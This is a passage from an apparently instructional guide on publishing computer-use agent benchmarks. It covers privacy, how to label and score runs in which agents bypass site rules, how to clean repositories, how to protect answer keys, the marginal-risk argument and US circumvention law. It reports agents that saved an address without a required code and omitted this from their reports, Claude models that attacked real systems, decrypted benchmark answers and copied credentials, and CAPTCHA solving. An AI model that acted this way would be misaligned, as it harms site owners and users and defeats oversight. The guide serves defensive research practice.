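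Cropping a screenshot keeps only the area around an action. Zha and colleagues' recorder saved a region of 400 by 300 pixels centred on each click, which is about 6% of a 1,920 by 1,080 screen. This removes most private material, but a name next to the clicked button remains visible.

Such crops could be enough for Zha and colleagues, who wanted to learn which information the auditors consulted. But the crops are poor training material for an agent that has to find the button on a full screen. The correct click is also always in the centre of the crop, so a model could succeed by clicking the middle every time. Wang and colleagues dealt with a related problem in full screenshots, where the mouse pointer was already on the correct button, by using a frame from before the pointer began to move.

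Because of these losses, invented accounts are better than masking for any dataset meant to train agents on screenshots. Masking makes more sense for a few images used as evidence, where the reader needs to see what the agent did but doesn't need the customer's name.

### Publishing, keeping or deleting real sessions

*SWE-chat* (2026) publishes sessions in which developers work with coding agents on public GitHub repositories. Developers opt in by installing a tool that logs their sessions and links them to their code changes. By September 2026 the dataset contained more than 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls from over 700 repositories.

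Wen and Li list this dataset among those that mask names, but masking can't do much to hide developers' identities, because a public code change usually shows its author's username and the link to the change is part of what makes the dataset useful. Developers are protected mainly by having chosen to take part and by their code already being public. Their conversations with the agent were not public, though, and may contain complaints about colleagues or show mistakes that never reached the finished code.

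Publishing the sessions helps other researchers. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated users from 89 recorded sessions to see how new agents would handle the same work. The sessions came from public collections, 24 from SWE-chat and 65 from another, so other teams can start from the same recordings.

In a separate part of the study, 16 developers supplied their own sessions and read simulated replays with three agents, and 14 then changed how they ranked the agents. A result like this depends on the participants' rankings, so a team can keep the sessions private and delete them when the study ends. Deletion removes the risk of a later leak, but nobody can then check whether the replays were faithful to the originals.

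For *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) sampled 20,000 sessions from users of an online coding agent and turned 129 of them into benchmark tasks. The users had consented to research on condition that the team protected their privacy, and the team removed sensitive data before using the sessions. The public release contains the scoring rules, summary statistics, documentation and selected prompts, but not the full collection of sessions.

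Outsiders can use this material to examine how the team scored the agents, but they can't repeat the scoring on all 129 tasks. Even the selected prompts need careful review, because an opening request can describe a person's project in a few sentences. In Wen and Li's invented interviews, the first of eight answers contained almost half of the personal details.

For sessions on private work, Shi and colleagues' approach is the more sensible default, preferably with a table of results for each task and gated access to the rest. Full publication is easier to justify when the work was already public and the people in the record agreed to be identifiable. Wen and Li were stricter still with their own data, withholding all 822 invented interviews and the matching names because the facts in them belong to real people.

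## Identifying and excluding trajectories that bypass policies

In step 4 of the lamp run, the agent saved a new delivery address without the code that the shop requires. Even after the group has removed passwords and names, the log still shows how the agent did this. The group has to identify such runs, decide how much of each to withhold, and report how this affects the score.

### Four kinds of policy

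An agent can break rules set by different people, and only the person who set a rule can waive it.

| Policy | Example in the lamp task | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Website terms and anti-automation barriers | The shop bans automated browsing, or shows a test meant to keep software out | The shop |
| Account rules | A change of address needs a code sent to the customer's phone | The shop |
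| Operator's instructions and limits | "Change nothing except the lamp order" | Whoever deploys the agent |
| Benchmark rules | Do not look up the answer; stop when a site denies access | The benchmark's designers |

The lamp group deploys the agent and designed the benchmark, so it can waive its own instructions and rules. It can't waive the shop's.

One action may break several rules, and the group should record each one. Step 4 breaks an account rule, and it also breaks the operator's limits if the instructions told the agent to stop at any barrier. The kind of rule broken affects what the group can release. For example, an agent that looks up the official answer online makes the score misleading, but its log doesn't show anyone how to change a stranger's order.

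A single "violation" label isn't enough, because an agent misinformed about its environment can follow its operator's instructions and still break into someone else's computer. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes accidents in Anthropic security tests where Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, and it attacked real systems.

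### What counts as a bypass

A run is a bypass if a rule or barrier covered the agent's action, the agent got past it, and nobody entitled to waive the rule had given permission. In the lamp task, the agent could have responded in five ways when the shop asked for the code.

| Outcome | What the agent does | Bypass? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Reports that it needs a code and ends the run | No |
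| Asking | Asks Anna Berg for the code and enters the one she supplies | No |
| Failing | Presses "Save" until it runs out of steps, without changing the address | No |
| Using a permitted route | Picks the shop's own option to confirm by email, using an inbox it has permission to read | No |
| Bypassing | Saves the address without any confirmation | Yes |

The definition leaves out intent because reviewers often can't tell from a log whether the agent understood the barrier, and a working method is just as reusable if the agent found it by accident. Reviewers can separately note what the agent wrote about the barrier. They should also mark failed attempts, because a method that didn't work on this shop may work on another.

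Suppose the shop blocks automated browsers but offers an official interface for software, and the agent changes the address there. This is a permitted route if the agent uses a key issued for that purpose and the interface's terms allow the change. It is a bypass if the agent uses a key it found in a settings file, or if the shop has refused agents everywhere, not just on its web pages. If the shop allows the interface but the benchmark requires a browser, the agent has broken only the benchmark's rule. The run may be invalid as a test of browsing, but the group has no reason to withhold it.

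Terms that ban all agents are harder to handle. If the lamp shop had such terms, every run would break them, including those that stopped at the code request. The group chose to test on that shop, so it should disclose that choice once for the whole benchmark and use the label only for what the agent did during a run.

An agent that continues after an explicit refusal during a run has bypassed a barrier, and the log shows it. Amazon gave such a refusal in September 2026, when it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), people who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that continued access by an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's conditions of use.

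A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to admit people and keep software out, so an agent that solves one without the site's permission has bypassed the CAPTCHA, even though the site then lets the agent in. Closing a cookie banner is not a bypass, because the site offers that choice to every visitor.

Benchmark designers can avoid some of these cases. ClawBench excludes tasks with strict identity checks, such as a mandatory phone code or a government ID, so it would have excluded the lamp task. This leaves fewer such cases in the released logs, but the benchmark can't show whether agents stop at those checks.

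### Reasons to withhold, and what each assumes

The strongest reason to withhold a trajectory that bypasses a policy is that it lists every click and request in order, so a reader may be able to repeat the bypass without understanding it. This reason applies only if the method works outside the original run, the weakness still exists, and the method isn't already widely known. It doesn't apply, for example, to a bypass that depends on a fault in the group's own mock shop. If a bypass exploits a real shop's address form, the group can release the steps after the shop fixes the form.

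Bypass runs may also teach other agents to bypass policies if someone trains a model on the logs without filtering them. This is realistic because developers often train on successful runs, and the harness marks the lamp run as a pass. Labelling bypass runs lets developers filter them out, which removes much of the risk, though nobody can make developers do it. Labelled runs are also useful for building systems that detect misbehaviour, which is a reason to share some of them under controlled access.

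Releasing a log may also harm the site where the bypass occurred. If readers can identify a real shop from the log, attackers may learn that its address form is weak, even when the log is too vague for them to repeat the bypass. Removing the shop's name may be enough if the screenshots and page structure don't identify it.

The group may also face legal claims, because the log is evidence of what its agent did on someone else's site. The legal risk depends on the site's terms, the country and what the agent did. Laws against distributing circumvention tools may also apply, mainly to the benchmark's code.

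Most of these reasons don't apply to a self-hosted site with invented customers, so the group can usually publish the run with a clear label. For a live site, the group should withhold at least the steps that reveal the method until the owner has had a chance to fix the problem.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known American case about agents and site permission is Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon had told Perplexity before and after Comet's launch that its agents were not welcome. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

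According to a summary by the law firm Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the injunction on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026), writing for the three judges, focused on the word "accesses". The law punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the Supreme Court has read access as entering the computer system. Comet runs on the user's computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. Because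 the assistant is a tool and not a person, Smith concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help.

Amazon had relied on an earlier case, Power Ventures, in which the same court held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Smith replied that the court had assumed access in that case without discussing it. He also pointed out that courts must read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users liable for helping Perplexity.

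The ruling covers only an early request for an injunction, on the facts then before the court. Smith leaves open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gains access, and whether the company might be liable under other laws. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

In August, Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against harmful agents and should set the terms on which agents enter (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin describes both this complaint and the blocking of Muse as relying on contract law instead of hacking law.

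A research group should be careful about relying on the August ruling. The group owns the account, gives the instructions and runs the browser, so on Smith's reasoning it is the user, and therefore the one accessing the site. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress meant to criminalize users for shopping with Comet, but those users were shopping in their own accounts, and the opinion doesn't cover an agent that gets past a confirmation code. The ruling also leaves the site's contract with its users intact.

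The wider legal question is whether an account holder's permission is enough for access or the site owner must also agree, and researchers have an interest in the answer. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) presents a brief in which the institute and two civil liberties groups warned the appeals court that Amazon's reading would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. Without settling that question, a labelling team can record that the site refused and the agent continued, and leave the legal consequences to a lawyer.

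### An audit that stopped at barriers

Researchers can study live websites without bypassing their defences. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, March 2026) tested whether an agent could find manipulative designs on the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. California law lets people request their data from these companies. The agent followed each site's request process up to the last step and looked for designs that made requests harder, such as hidden instructions or demands for unnecessary documents.

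When a CAPTCHA or bot-detection system blocked the agent, Sun and colleagues recorded a failure and did not try to bypass the block. They also did not disguise the agent as an ordinary browser or rotate its network address. They accept that this limits which sites they can cover.

They sorted failures into six categories.

| Reason for failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Browser or network problem | 26.7% |
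| Security barrier | 25.8% |
| Incomplete use of a form | 24.4% |
| Request process not found | 10.1% |
| Unreadable format, such as some PDFs | 7.8% |
| Fault in the agent's own planning or output | 5.1% |

A breakdown like this lets readers distinguish an agent that couldn't use a form from one that a website turned away. The agent had to assign the category itself and supply evidence. Sun and colleagues found few errors in their pilot tests, but self-reports are less suitable for bypasses. In its final answer, the lamp agent reported the new address but didn't mention the missing code.

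The agent's software recorded 89% of the 356 sites in the main deployment as finished. The team lowered this to 79% after checking for the six kinds of failure. The failed runs count against the completion rate, but the team left them out of its accuracy and prevalence figures. This is reasonable, because nobody can judge a request form that the agent never reached, and the paper explains the exclusion.

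The agent finished on about 79% of the 356 websites and found unnecessary barriers on 48.6% of those. Even if every label on the finished sites is correct, the share across all 356 could be anywhere from about 38%, if none of the unfinished sites had such barriers, to about 59%, if all of them did. The rate on the finished sites may not apply to the rest, because sites that block agents may well differ from those that don't.

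### Labelling the runs

Suppose the lamp group has 200 runs to label. It should write the labelling rules before anyone calculates the scores, because each labelling decision can raise or lower the scores. The rules should contain the definition of a bypass, examples of borderline cases, the agent's full instructions and a dated copy of each site's terms, since sites change their terms and reviewers need the version that applied on the day of the run.

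Software can then flag runs for review by looking for page text about verification or denied access, server responses that refuse a request, visits to web addresses outside the permitted list, and words such as "workaround" in the agent's reasoning. The best check for the lamp task compares the result with the steps that should have led to it. If the address changed but the shop never accepted a code, someone needs to read the run.

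These searches should cover every run, including crashed runs and tests of the setup. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic initially searched about 141,000 transcripts that it believed involved internet access during security tests, and found three incidents. That search left out a separate batch of affected transcripts. A wider search found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system.

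Suppose the flags pick out 60 of the 200 runs. Two people should read all 60, plus a random sample of the other 140, without seeing each other's labels. Hiding the grade and the model's name makes it harder for them to favour a result. A sample of 40 will probably include widespread problems but can miss rare ones. If three bypasses remain among the 140, the sample will miss all three about 36% of the time. If the readers find even one bypass in the sample, the group should improve the flags and search again.

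Raw agreement between the readers can look better than it is. When a label is rare, two people can agree on most runs simply by rarely using it. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of runs on which the readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each reader marks 40 of the 100 runs as bypasses, and they have 35 of these in common. They disagree on ten runs, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, which makes κ about 0.79.

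In ClawBench, Zhang and colleagues compared their judging model's verdicts with those of human reviewers on whether an agent had completed each of 153 tasks. For GPT-5.4, the verdicts matched on 85% of runs and differed on 23. The judge passed 10 runs and the humans passed 13, so unless the published figures contain an error, they passed none in common. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which succeeded more often, the same arithmetic gives 47 passes in common, out of 51 by the judge and 53 by the humans. A judge that reliably identifies common successes may still be useless for identifying rare ones, and policy bypasses may also be rare.

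Practice can help human readers label more consistently. In Sun and colleagues' audit, two annotators labelled manipulative designs on 20 websites and reached a kappa of 0.52. They then discussed their disagreements, clarified the boundaries and labelled 20 more sites, reaching 0.74. These figures are for website designs and don't predict agreement on bypasses, but a group could use the same method to train its readers on a small batch before they label the rest.

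Each confirmed run then needs a reason code that names the kind of policy, the outcome and the grounds for withholding any material. The lamp run's code could be "account rule; bypass; reusable method". If the code were only "excluded for safety", readers couldn't tell this run from one in which the agent looked up an answer.

Disputed runs go to a third person, who reads both explanations before deciding. If the dispute shows that a rule is unclear, the group should rewrite the rule and recheck the runs already labelled under it. If the dispute is about whether the site gave permission, the group may have to ask the site. Any run that remains in doubt should keep a "disputed" label in the published table. In a set of 200, ten disputed successes could change the share of successes within the rules by five percentage points.

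### Three scores from the same runs

Suppose the agent succeeds in 120 of the 200 runs, and the readers find a bypass in 40 runs, 30 of which were successes. The group can then calculate three scores.

| Treatment of bypass runs | Calculation | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them as graded | 120 / 200 | 60% | How often the agent produced the requested result |
| Drop them | 90 / 160 | 56.25% | How often it succeeded in runs without a bypass |
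| Count them as failures | 90 / 200 | 45% | How often it succeeded within the rules |

Dropping the bypass runs can reward an agent for breaking rules. A more careful agent might meet the same 40 barriers, stop at every one and do equally well on the other 160 runs. It would have 90 successes in 200 runs and no bypasses, so it would score 45% in all three rows. Dropping the bypass runs would remove the rule-breaking agent's 40 hardest runs from its total and put it 11.25 points ahead, although both agents succeeded within the rules 90 times.

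Counting bypasses as failures avoids this, but the resulting 45% may understate what the agent would achieve if it followed the rules, because it may have overlooked a permitted route in some of the 40 tasks. A rule-following version would score 45% if none of those tasks had such a route, and 65% (130 out of 200) if it could complete all of them that way.

An agent also gets no credit in the 45% figure for stopping when it should. Under ClawBench's grading rules, a run can pass if something blocks the agent at an approved end point after it has completed every earlier step, but other external blocks can count as failures. A group whose tasks contain barriers should therefore also report how often the agent stopped correctly.

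The group should publish all three scores. Readers can compare the 60% with results from older benchmarks that were not screened for bypasses, and the 45% is the best headline figure for anyone deciding whether to use the agent. The 56.25% is useful mainly because outsiders will get that score if they grade only the released trajectories.

Policy bypasses occur in 20% of all runs but in 25% (30 of 120) of the successful ones. A developer who downloads the unfiltered logs and keeps only the successful runs as training data would therefore have a higher share of bypasses than in the original set.

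### What to publish about a withheld run

Readers can calculate these scores only if every withheld run keeps its row in the results table. The row should give the run and task numbers, the model, the original grade, the bypass label, the reason code and a list of the withheld parts. The row for the lamp run could show that the agent passed, that it bypassed an account rule, and that the group withheld the reasoning, actions and traffic of step 4. Naming the omitted items lets others compare results on the same set, as with the OSWorld tasks that researchers dropped because of account problems.

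Benchmark developers can describe the runs they withhold in general terms, as Anthropic did in its disclosures about its own models. The Next Web reports that, in the security tests mistakenly connected to the internet, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 "attacked a real company's website across four separate runs". This level of detail tells readers which models were involved and what they did without giving them anything to copy.

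Anthropic also notified everyone affected, according to The Next Web. A research group should likewise tell a site's owner promptly, well before the paper comes out, even if the group thinks the incident did little harm. For example, it might consider an agent's false report to a public tip line harmless, but someone would still have had to check it.

A list of incidents can't show how common the behaviour is because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong. Four attacks in ten runs would be far more worrying than four in ten thousand. A benchmark table with a row for every run gives readers both the number of attacks and the total number of runs.

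Even a short row can show attackers which shop has a flaw if it names a live shop and records that an agent changed an address without the required code. Until the shop has fixed the problem, the group should replace the shop's name with a neutral label and describe the task more broadly, for example as "change account details on a retail site". The group can keep the grade and the reason code so that the scores still add up.

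## Preparing benchmark code and judging its misuse risk

Withholding step 4 of the lamp run achieves little if the group also publishes a script that saves an address without the confirmation code. The code repository can also contain the answers to the benchmark tasks and passwords that the group removed from its logs. The group has to remove the passwords from the code, protect the answers and decide whether any working part of the code is too risky to release.

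### Cleaning the repository

**Configuration.** The group should start by moving every key, password, account name and private server address out of the program into a separate private file. The public repository gets a template with the same settings and invented values. The private file also serves as a list of exact strings to search for everywhere else.

Programs often contain a fallback value for a missing setting, and that value may be a real key. To check for this, the group can run the public version on a clean computer without the private file. If the program still reaches a paid service or a real account, a credential remains in the code.

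**Version history.** Most groups track their code with Git, which stores a snapshot of the project at every commit, or saved version. If a developer commits the model key on Monday and deletes it on Tuesday, a search of the current files won't find it. Monday's snapshot still contains the key, though, and anyone who copies the repository normally gets that snapshot too.

Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents and the identifier of the commit before it. Removing the key from Monday's commit therefore changes that commit's identifier and every later one, so the group has to rewrite the history from Monday onwards. Old copies can remain on colleagues' computers and on the hosting site, so the group should revoke the key first.

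A research group rarely needs to publish its full commit history. It can copy the cleaned files into a new repository and make a single first commit. This also keeps old customer records and deleted scripts out of the release, which revoking a key would not do. Outsiders cannot see how the code changed, so the group should state which internal version produced the published results and keep a private copy of that version.

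Agents also read old versions of the code. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) tested whether coding agents can tell which of their earlier checks still hold after someone else changes the code. In 19 of 24 sessions in an early round, the agent looked up the changes in the version history instead of working them out. In one session, the agent used the files' modification times for the same purpose. The team then took the reference code out of version control and gave all its files the same old timestamp.

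A Jupyter notebook combines code with its results and saves whatever the code last displayed. If a researcher once displayed the shop's customer table, Anna Berg's row may still be in the file. The group should clear all saved output and rerun the notebook with invented data.

Python saves compiled copies of programs in cache folders, and these can contain a key that someone has since deleted from the source. Hsu and colleagues found that leftover compiled files in their test environment held an older revision of the reference code. Copying only listed files into the release is safer than trying to delete every cache and backup from a working folder.

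**Container images.** A container image consists of layers, each recording the file changes from one build step. If one step copies in the settings file and a later step deletes it, the running container doesn't show the file, but anyone who downloads the image can still extract it from the earlier layer. A step that copies the whole project folder may also bring in the Git history.

The group should rebuild the image from the cleaned files and run its secret scanner on every layer. If the build needs a key, the group should supply it through the build tool's feature for temporary secrets, because an ordinary build argument can remain in the image's command history.

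The lamp group's mock shop needs a default administrator account. Using the same password in every installation would carry the same risk as WebArena Verified's published GitLab login. A start-up script can instead generate a new password for each installation and set the shop to accept connections only from the computer it runs on. The group should also delete its developers' own accounts from the image.

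A fixture is a file that a test needs in place before it starts, and some tests need fixtures that contain credentials. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents go beyond what the user asked. In one task, the user asks the agent to move a database to a new format, and the folder also contains a file of production credentials. All four combinations of agent and model that the paper shows for this task copied the credentials into files they created.

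Qu and colleagues used invented credentials that don't work, and checked the fixture library by hand for real personal information. With real credentials, each of those runs would have produced new copies for the publisher to find in a release that covers 10,000 runs.

Even when a password is fake, the server address next to it may be real. The invented address in the database task has the format of one hosted by Amazon, so an agent that tries it outside a sealed test environment could contact a stranger's machine. Using addresses under a domain reserved for examples avoids this.

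### Protecting the answer key

The answer key of a computer-use benchmark includes the tests, reference solutions, human demonstrations and any successful trajectory, since another agent can copy its steps. *Glasseek* (2026), a study of web-search agents, gives examples of five forms of answer leakage, and in one of them an agent found earlier agents' solution traces. Publishing logs so that others can check a score may therefore make later scores on the same benchmark less reliable.

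*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) sorts such leaks by what the agent finds: only the benchmark's name or a question number, the passage the question was based on, or the question and answer together. If the agent finds the answer, the result is worthless as evidence of research skill. Even the benchmark's name can tell an agent what to look for.

This happened with BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. Its encrypted answers and the key to decrypt them were both public. This kind of encryption keeps the answers out of ordinary search results and prevents accidental reading, but it can't stop anyone who sets out to read them.

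In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had concluded that it was taking a test, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers on two of the 1,266 questions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. It tried the same approach on 16 others and failed. Anthropic did not class this as a security problem, because nobody had told the model to limit its search.

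The effect on the score was small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that an improved check flagged 11 runs with unintended solutions in the multi-agent configuration. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single agent, the check flagged three more runs, which Anthropic counted as wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 flagged multi-agent runs, but only five of its answers were still correct when Anthropic reran the questions with the leaks blocked.

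The small corrections suggest that those scores are roughly right, but they don't show that the answer key is well protected. The model decrypted all 1,266 answers, although it needed only one at a time. Anthropic's original check also missed the runs that the improved check flagged, and an outsider with only the scores could not have found them.

Publishers can protect answers in several ways, and each leaves a gap.

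| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption with a public key | Accidental reading | Deliberate decryption |
| Blocking known leaks during a run | Retrieval from listed sources | New copies, and answers that the model learned in training |
| Grading on a private server | Direct access to the answers | Faults in a grader that outsiders can't inspect |
| New tasks for each round | Reuse of old answers | Differences in difficulty between rounds |

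*Glasseek* describes this kind of blocking, which applies the same filters to the agent's search queries and to the results. On a self-hosted site, the group can disconnect the agent from the open web. It should also keep the grader outside the agent's environment, as Hsu and colleagues did with 576 hidden checks that ran only after each session.

How much secrecy a task needs depends on what its answer gives away. The lamp instruction already states the new address, so an agent that reads the expected result still has to operate the shop. But if the task is to report how many orders the shop received in March, the agent can just copy the answer. A reference script that carries out the task would help an agent with either task.

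### Split releases and canary strings

Hsu and colleagues generate their test projects with software, so they know the correct answer to every question. They expected web crawlers to copy the projects within weeks of publication, which would spoil the test for everyone else. They therefore published only the generator's design, the procedures, the definitions of the measures and the analysis code. Researchers who want the generated projects, hidden tests or answers must justify their request.

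Outsiders can use the public part to judge the method and build their own projects, but not to re-score the original 42 sessions. A group that releases a working generator also has to protect the seed, the starting number used to generate each project, because anyone with both the generator and the seed may be able to rebuild the answers.

Hsu and colleagues put a different canary string, a marker that makes copying easier to detect, in the archive they send to each requester. If a string later appears on a website or in a model's output, the team can tell which archive the text came from, but not whether the requester published the archive or someone stole it. Two requesters could also find and delete the strings by comparing their copies.

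*AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether agents treat people differently according to their names, uses a single string of 28 characters. Its detection software looks for exact copies and then for near copies, with similarity defined as

similarity = 1 − *d* / 28,

where *d* is the number of single-character edits that separate a 28-character passage from the string. The software flags anything at 0.85 or above, which allows four edits. In 528 pieces of text that should not have contained the string, the highest similarity was 0.308, so false alarms seem unlikely.

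The paper says the canary string can flag exposure to the benchmark but is not a contamination test. A match shows that text from the benchmark reached the model in training or in a prompt, but not that the model memorised any answers. The absence of a match is weak evidence that the model wasn't exposed, because a model can learn from a paraphrase that never included the string.

The same string is on every private test item and in the public repository. A model that repeats it may have learned it from the public copy, so a match can't show that the private items leaked. A string that appears only in the private files would be better evidence of a leak.

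Canary strings can also help keep benchmark files out of training data, but only if AI developers search for the strings and remove the files that contain them. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a LessWrong post, several leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, have reproduced the string from BIG-bench, a 2022 benchmark. Google filters out benchmark text by other methods, which the post argues are weaker. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replies that they are stronger, because they can catch benchmark questions in files without a canary.

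A canary takes almost no effort to add, so the lamp group should put one in every file that contains tasks, answers or trajectories. The group shouldn't rely on the canary to keep anything secret.

*AgentFairBench* publishes a hash of each private item and of the whole collection to show that nobody changed the items after seeing the results. The group should use a keyed hash for answers short enough to guess, because anyone could check guesses against an ordinary hash.

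### The marginal-risk argument

Code with no secrets in it can still help someone do harm. Researchers who publish such code often rely on a marginal-risk argument, which compares the harm likely with the release to the harm likely without it. The argument has three premises:

1. The release adds little to what people can already download or cheaply build.
2. Few people who want to do harm would gain an ability that they lack.
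3. Defenders would gain more than attackers.

Cybench, a 2024 benchmark of tasks from professional hacking contests, used all three to justify releasing its code and data in full. Other researchers had already published similar agents, and security professionals had long used open-source tools for automated attacks on their own systems. The agents were also weak. In the main test, the best of eight models solved 17.5% of the tasks unaided, and no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Its developers expected the benchmark to help defenders find flaws and to give governments evidence for regulation.

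Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (May 2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, give more weight to how easily an attacker could recreate the material. They describe how a website can use a classifier to identify which model is operating a browser, which could help an attacker choose methods that work on that model. They released their labelled recordings and harness openly. They argue that restricting access to the recordings would slow defensive research but do little to stop an attacker, who could collect a small number of recordings and train a similar classifier.

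Collecting the recordings took three days, and an additional set made with other software cost $680, which supports the point that attackers could collect their own. But defenders could do the same, which weakens the claim that gating the recordings would hold them back. A better reason for open release is that defenders benefit from testing their methods on the same data, while an attacker needs only one classifier that works.

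In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) studied reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used CAPTCHA. They published 1,000 labelled image challenges and the prompt they used to classify images, but withheld the program that carries out the full attack on a live site. So outsiders can check the image classification but can't rerun the live test. Sivakorn and Gottlieb reported their findings to Google on 6 September 2026, before the final version of the paper came out.

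The paper argues that people without technical skills can now build a solver with an AI assistant. If so, withholding the program is only a small obstacle, though it may still stop people who would run a finished program but wouldn't bother to make one. Defenders lose little from this, because Google already has the report and other researchers have the images.

The third premise depends heavily on the number of defenders. If a flaw affects one shop, a private report gives the only defender everything it needs, and publishing a working script mainly helps attackers. The case for publication is stronger when a weakness affects every company that makes browser agents, because the researchers can't contact all of them.

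None of the three teams measured how many attackers or defenders would use its release, so their decisions rest on judgement. That judgement is especially likely to be wrong in two situations.

**Small releases can add up.** Suppose building an attack takes 100 days of work, and ten research groups each publish something that cuts the remaining work by 10%. Each group can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together the ten releases cut the work to 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 days. A group that cites earlier releases as a reason to publish makes it easier for the next group to do the same. Such a group should therefore ask what someone could build by combining its code with everything already public, and whether its release supplies the last missing part.

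**Models can improve after publication.** Cybench acknowledged that agents might soon become much more capable, and the January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 confirmed this. The weakness of the 2024 agents was therefore a poor basis for a permanent decision. The existence of similar tools has proved a better reason, since an old agent program adds little to the coding agents anyone can now install.

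A group can't recall code once it has published it, so when the case is close, it makes sense to withhold the risky part and set a date to reconsider releasing it. The group should also decide separately for each part of a repository, because the risk is rarely spread evenly.

| Part of the lamp benchmark | What an attacker gains | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Browser harness | Almost nothing beyond public automation tools | Publish |
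| Mock shop and tasks | Practice on an invented site | Publish |
| Grader that detects a missing confirmation | Very little, and others can use it to test whether agents stop | Publish |
| Reference solution that uses a permitted route | Very little, but other agents could copy it | Keep private while the benchmark is in use |
| Script that skips the confirmation on a real shop | A working method | Withhold and tell the shop |

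The group can replace a withheld script with a short file that exits with an explanation, so that users don't mistake the missing script for a bug. The group must then check the version history and the image layers for older copies of the script.

### US law on circumvention tools

A release that passes this test may still be illegal. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It also bans offering the public tools for doing so, and a free download can count as offering one.

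The ban covers a tool if its main purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercially significant use, or if someone markets it for circumvention. It is unlikely to cover a general browser harness, which has many other uses, but much more likely to cover a program that only gets past a site's CAPTCHA.

In *Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* (2007), a federal court in California treated a CAPTCHA as an access control. It found that Ticketmaster would probably win its claim against a company whose software got past the puzzles, and granted a preliminary injunction. The ruling came early in the case and doesn't bind other courts. The law also applies less clearly to the lamp run, because the shop's confirmation code protects a customer's account, and it isn't clear that it protects a copyrighted work. Appeals courts disagree about whether the circumvention must be connected to copyright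 infringement. The Federal Circuit required a connection in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), but the Ninth Circuit did not in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010).

The exceptions for research are narrower than many researchers might expect:

- **Encryption research.** Researchers may make circumvention tools and share them with collaborators or with someone who is verifying the work. They must have obtained the encrypted copy lawfully and tried to get permission. The exception doesn't extend to a public download, and a CAPTCHA isn't encryption.
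- **Security testing.** Researchers may make and distribute tools solely for testing a computer system with its owner's or operator's permission, provided the tools don't otherwise break the ban. The lamp group can give itself permission to test its mock shop, but only the real shop can permit tests of its own site.
- **Temporary exemptions.** Every three years the Librarian of Congress, who heads the national library, can exempt certain uses. The exemptions of October 2024 include good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer system with the permission of its owner or operator. They cover the act of circumvention but not the distribution of tools, which the Librarian has no power to exempt. In the same round, the Librarian refused a proposed exemption for research into bias and other harms in generative AI.

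A group that breaks the ban can face a civil claim even if it earns nothing from the tool. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The August 2026 ruling in Perplexity's favour doesn't settle these questions, because it concerned who accesses a computer under the anti-hacking law, not who may distribute a tool. A group that wants to publish code for getting past a live site's barrier should get legal advice before uploading anything.

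## Giving outside researchers access to withheld material

The runs a group withholds are often the ones outsiders most need to read. The lamp group holds back step 4 because it shows how to save an address without the confirmation code. A safety researcher wants to read that step to find out why the agent didn't stop. The shop needs it to fix the form, and Anna Berg may want to know what the agent did in her account.

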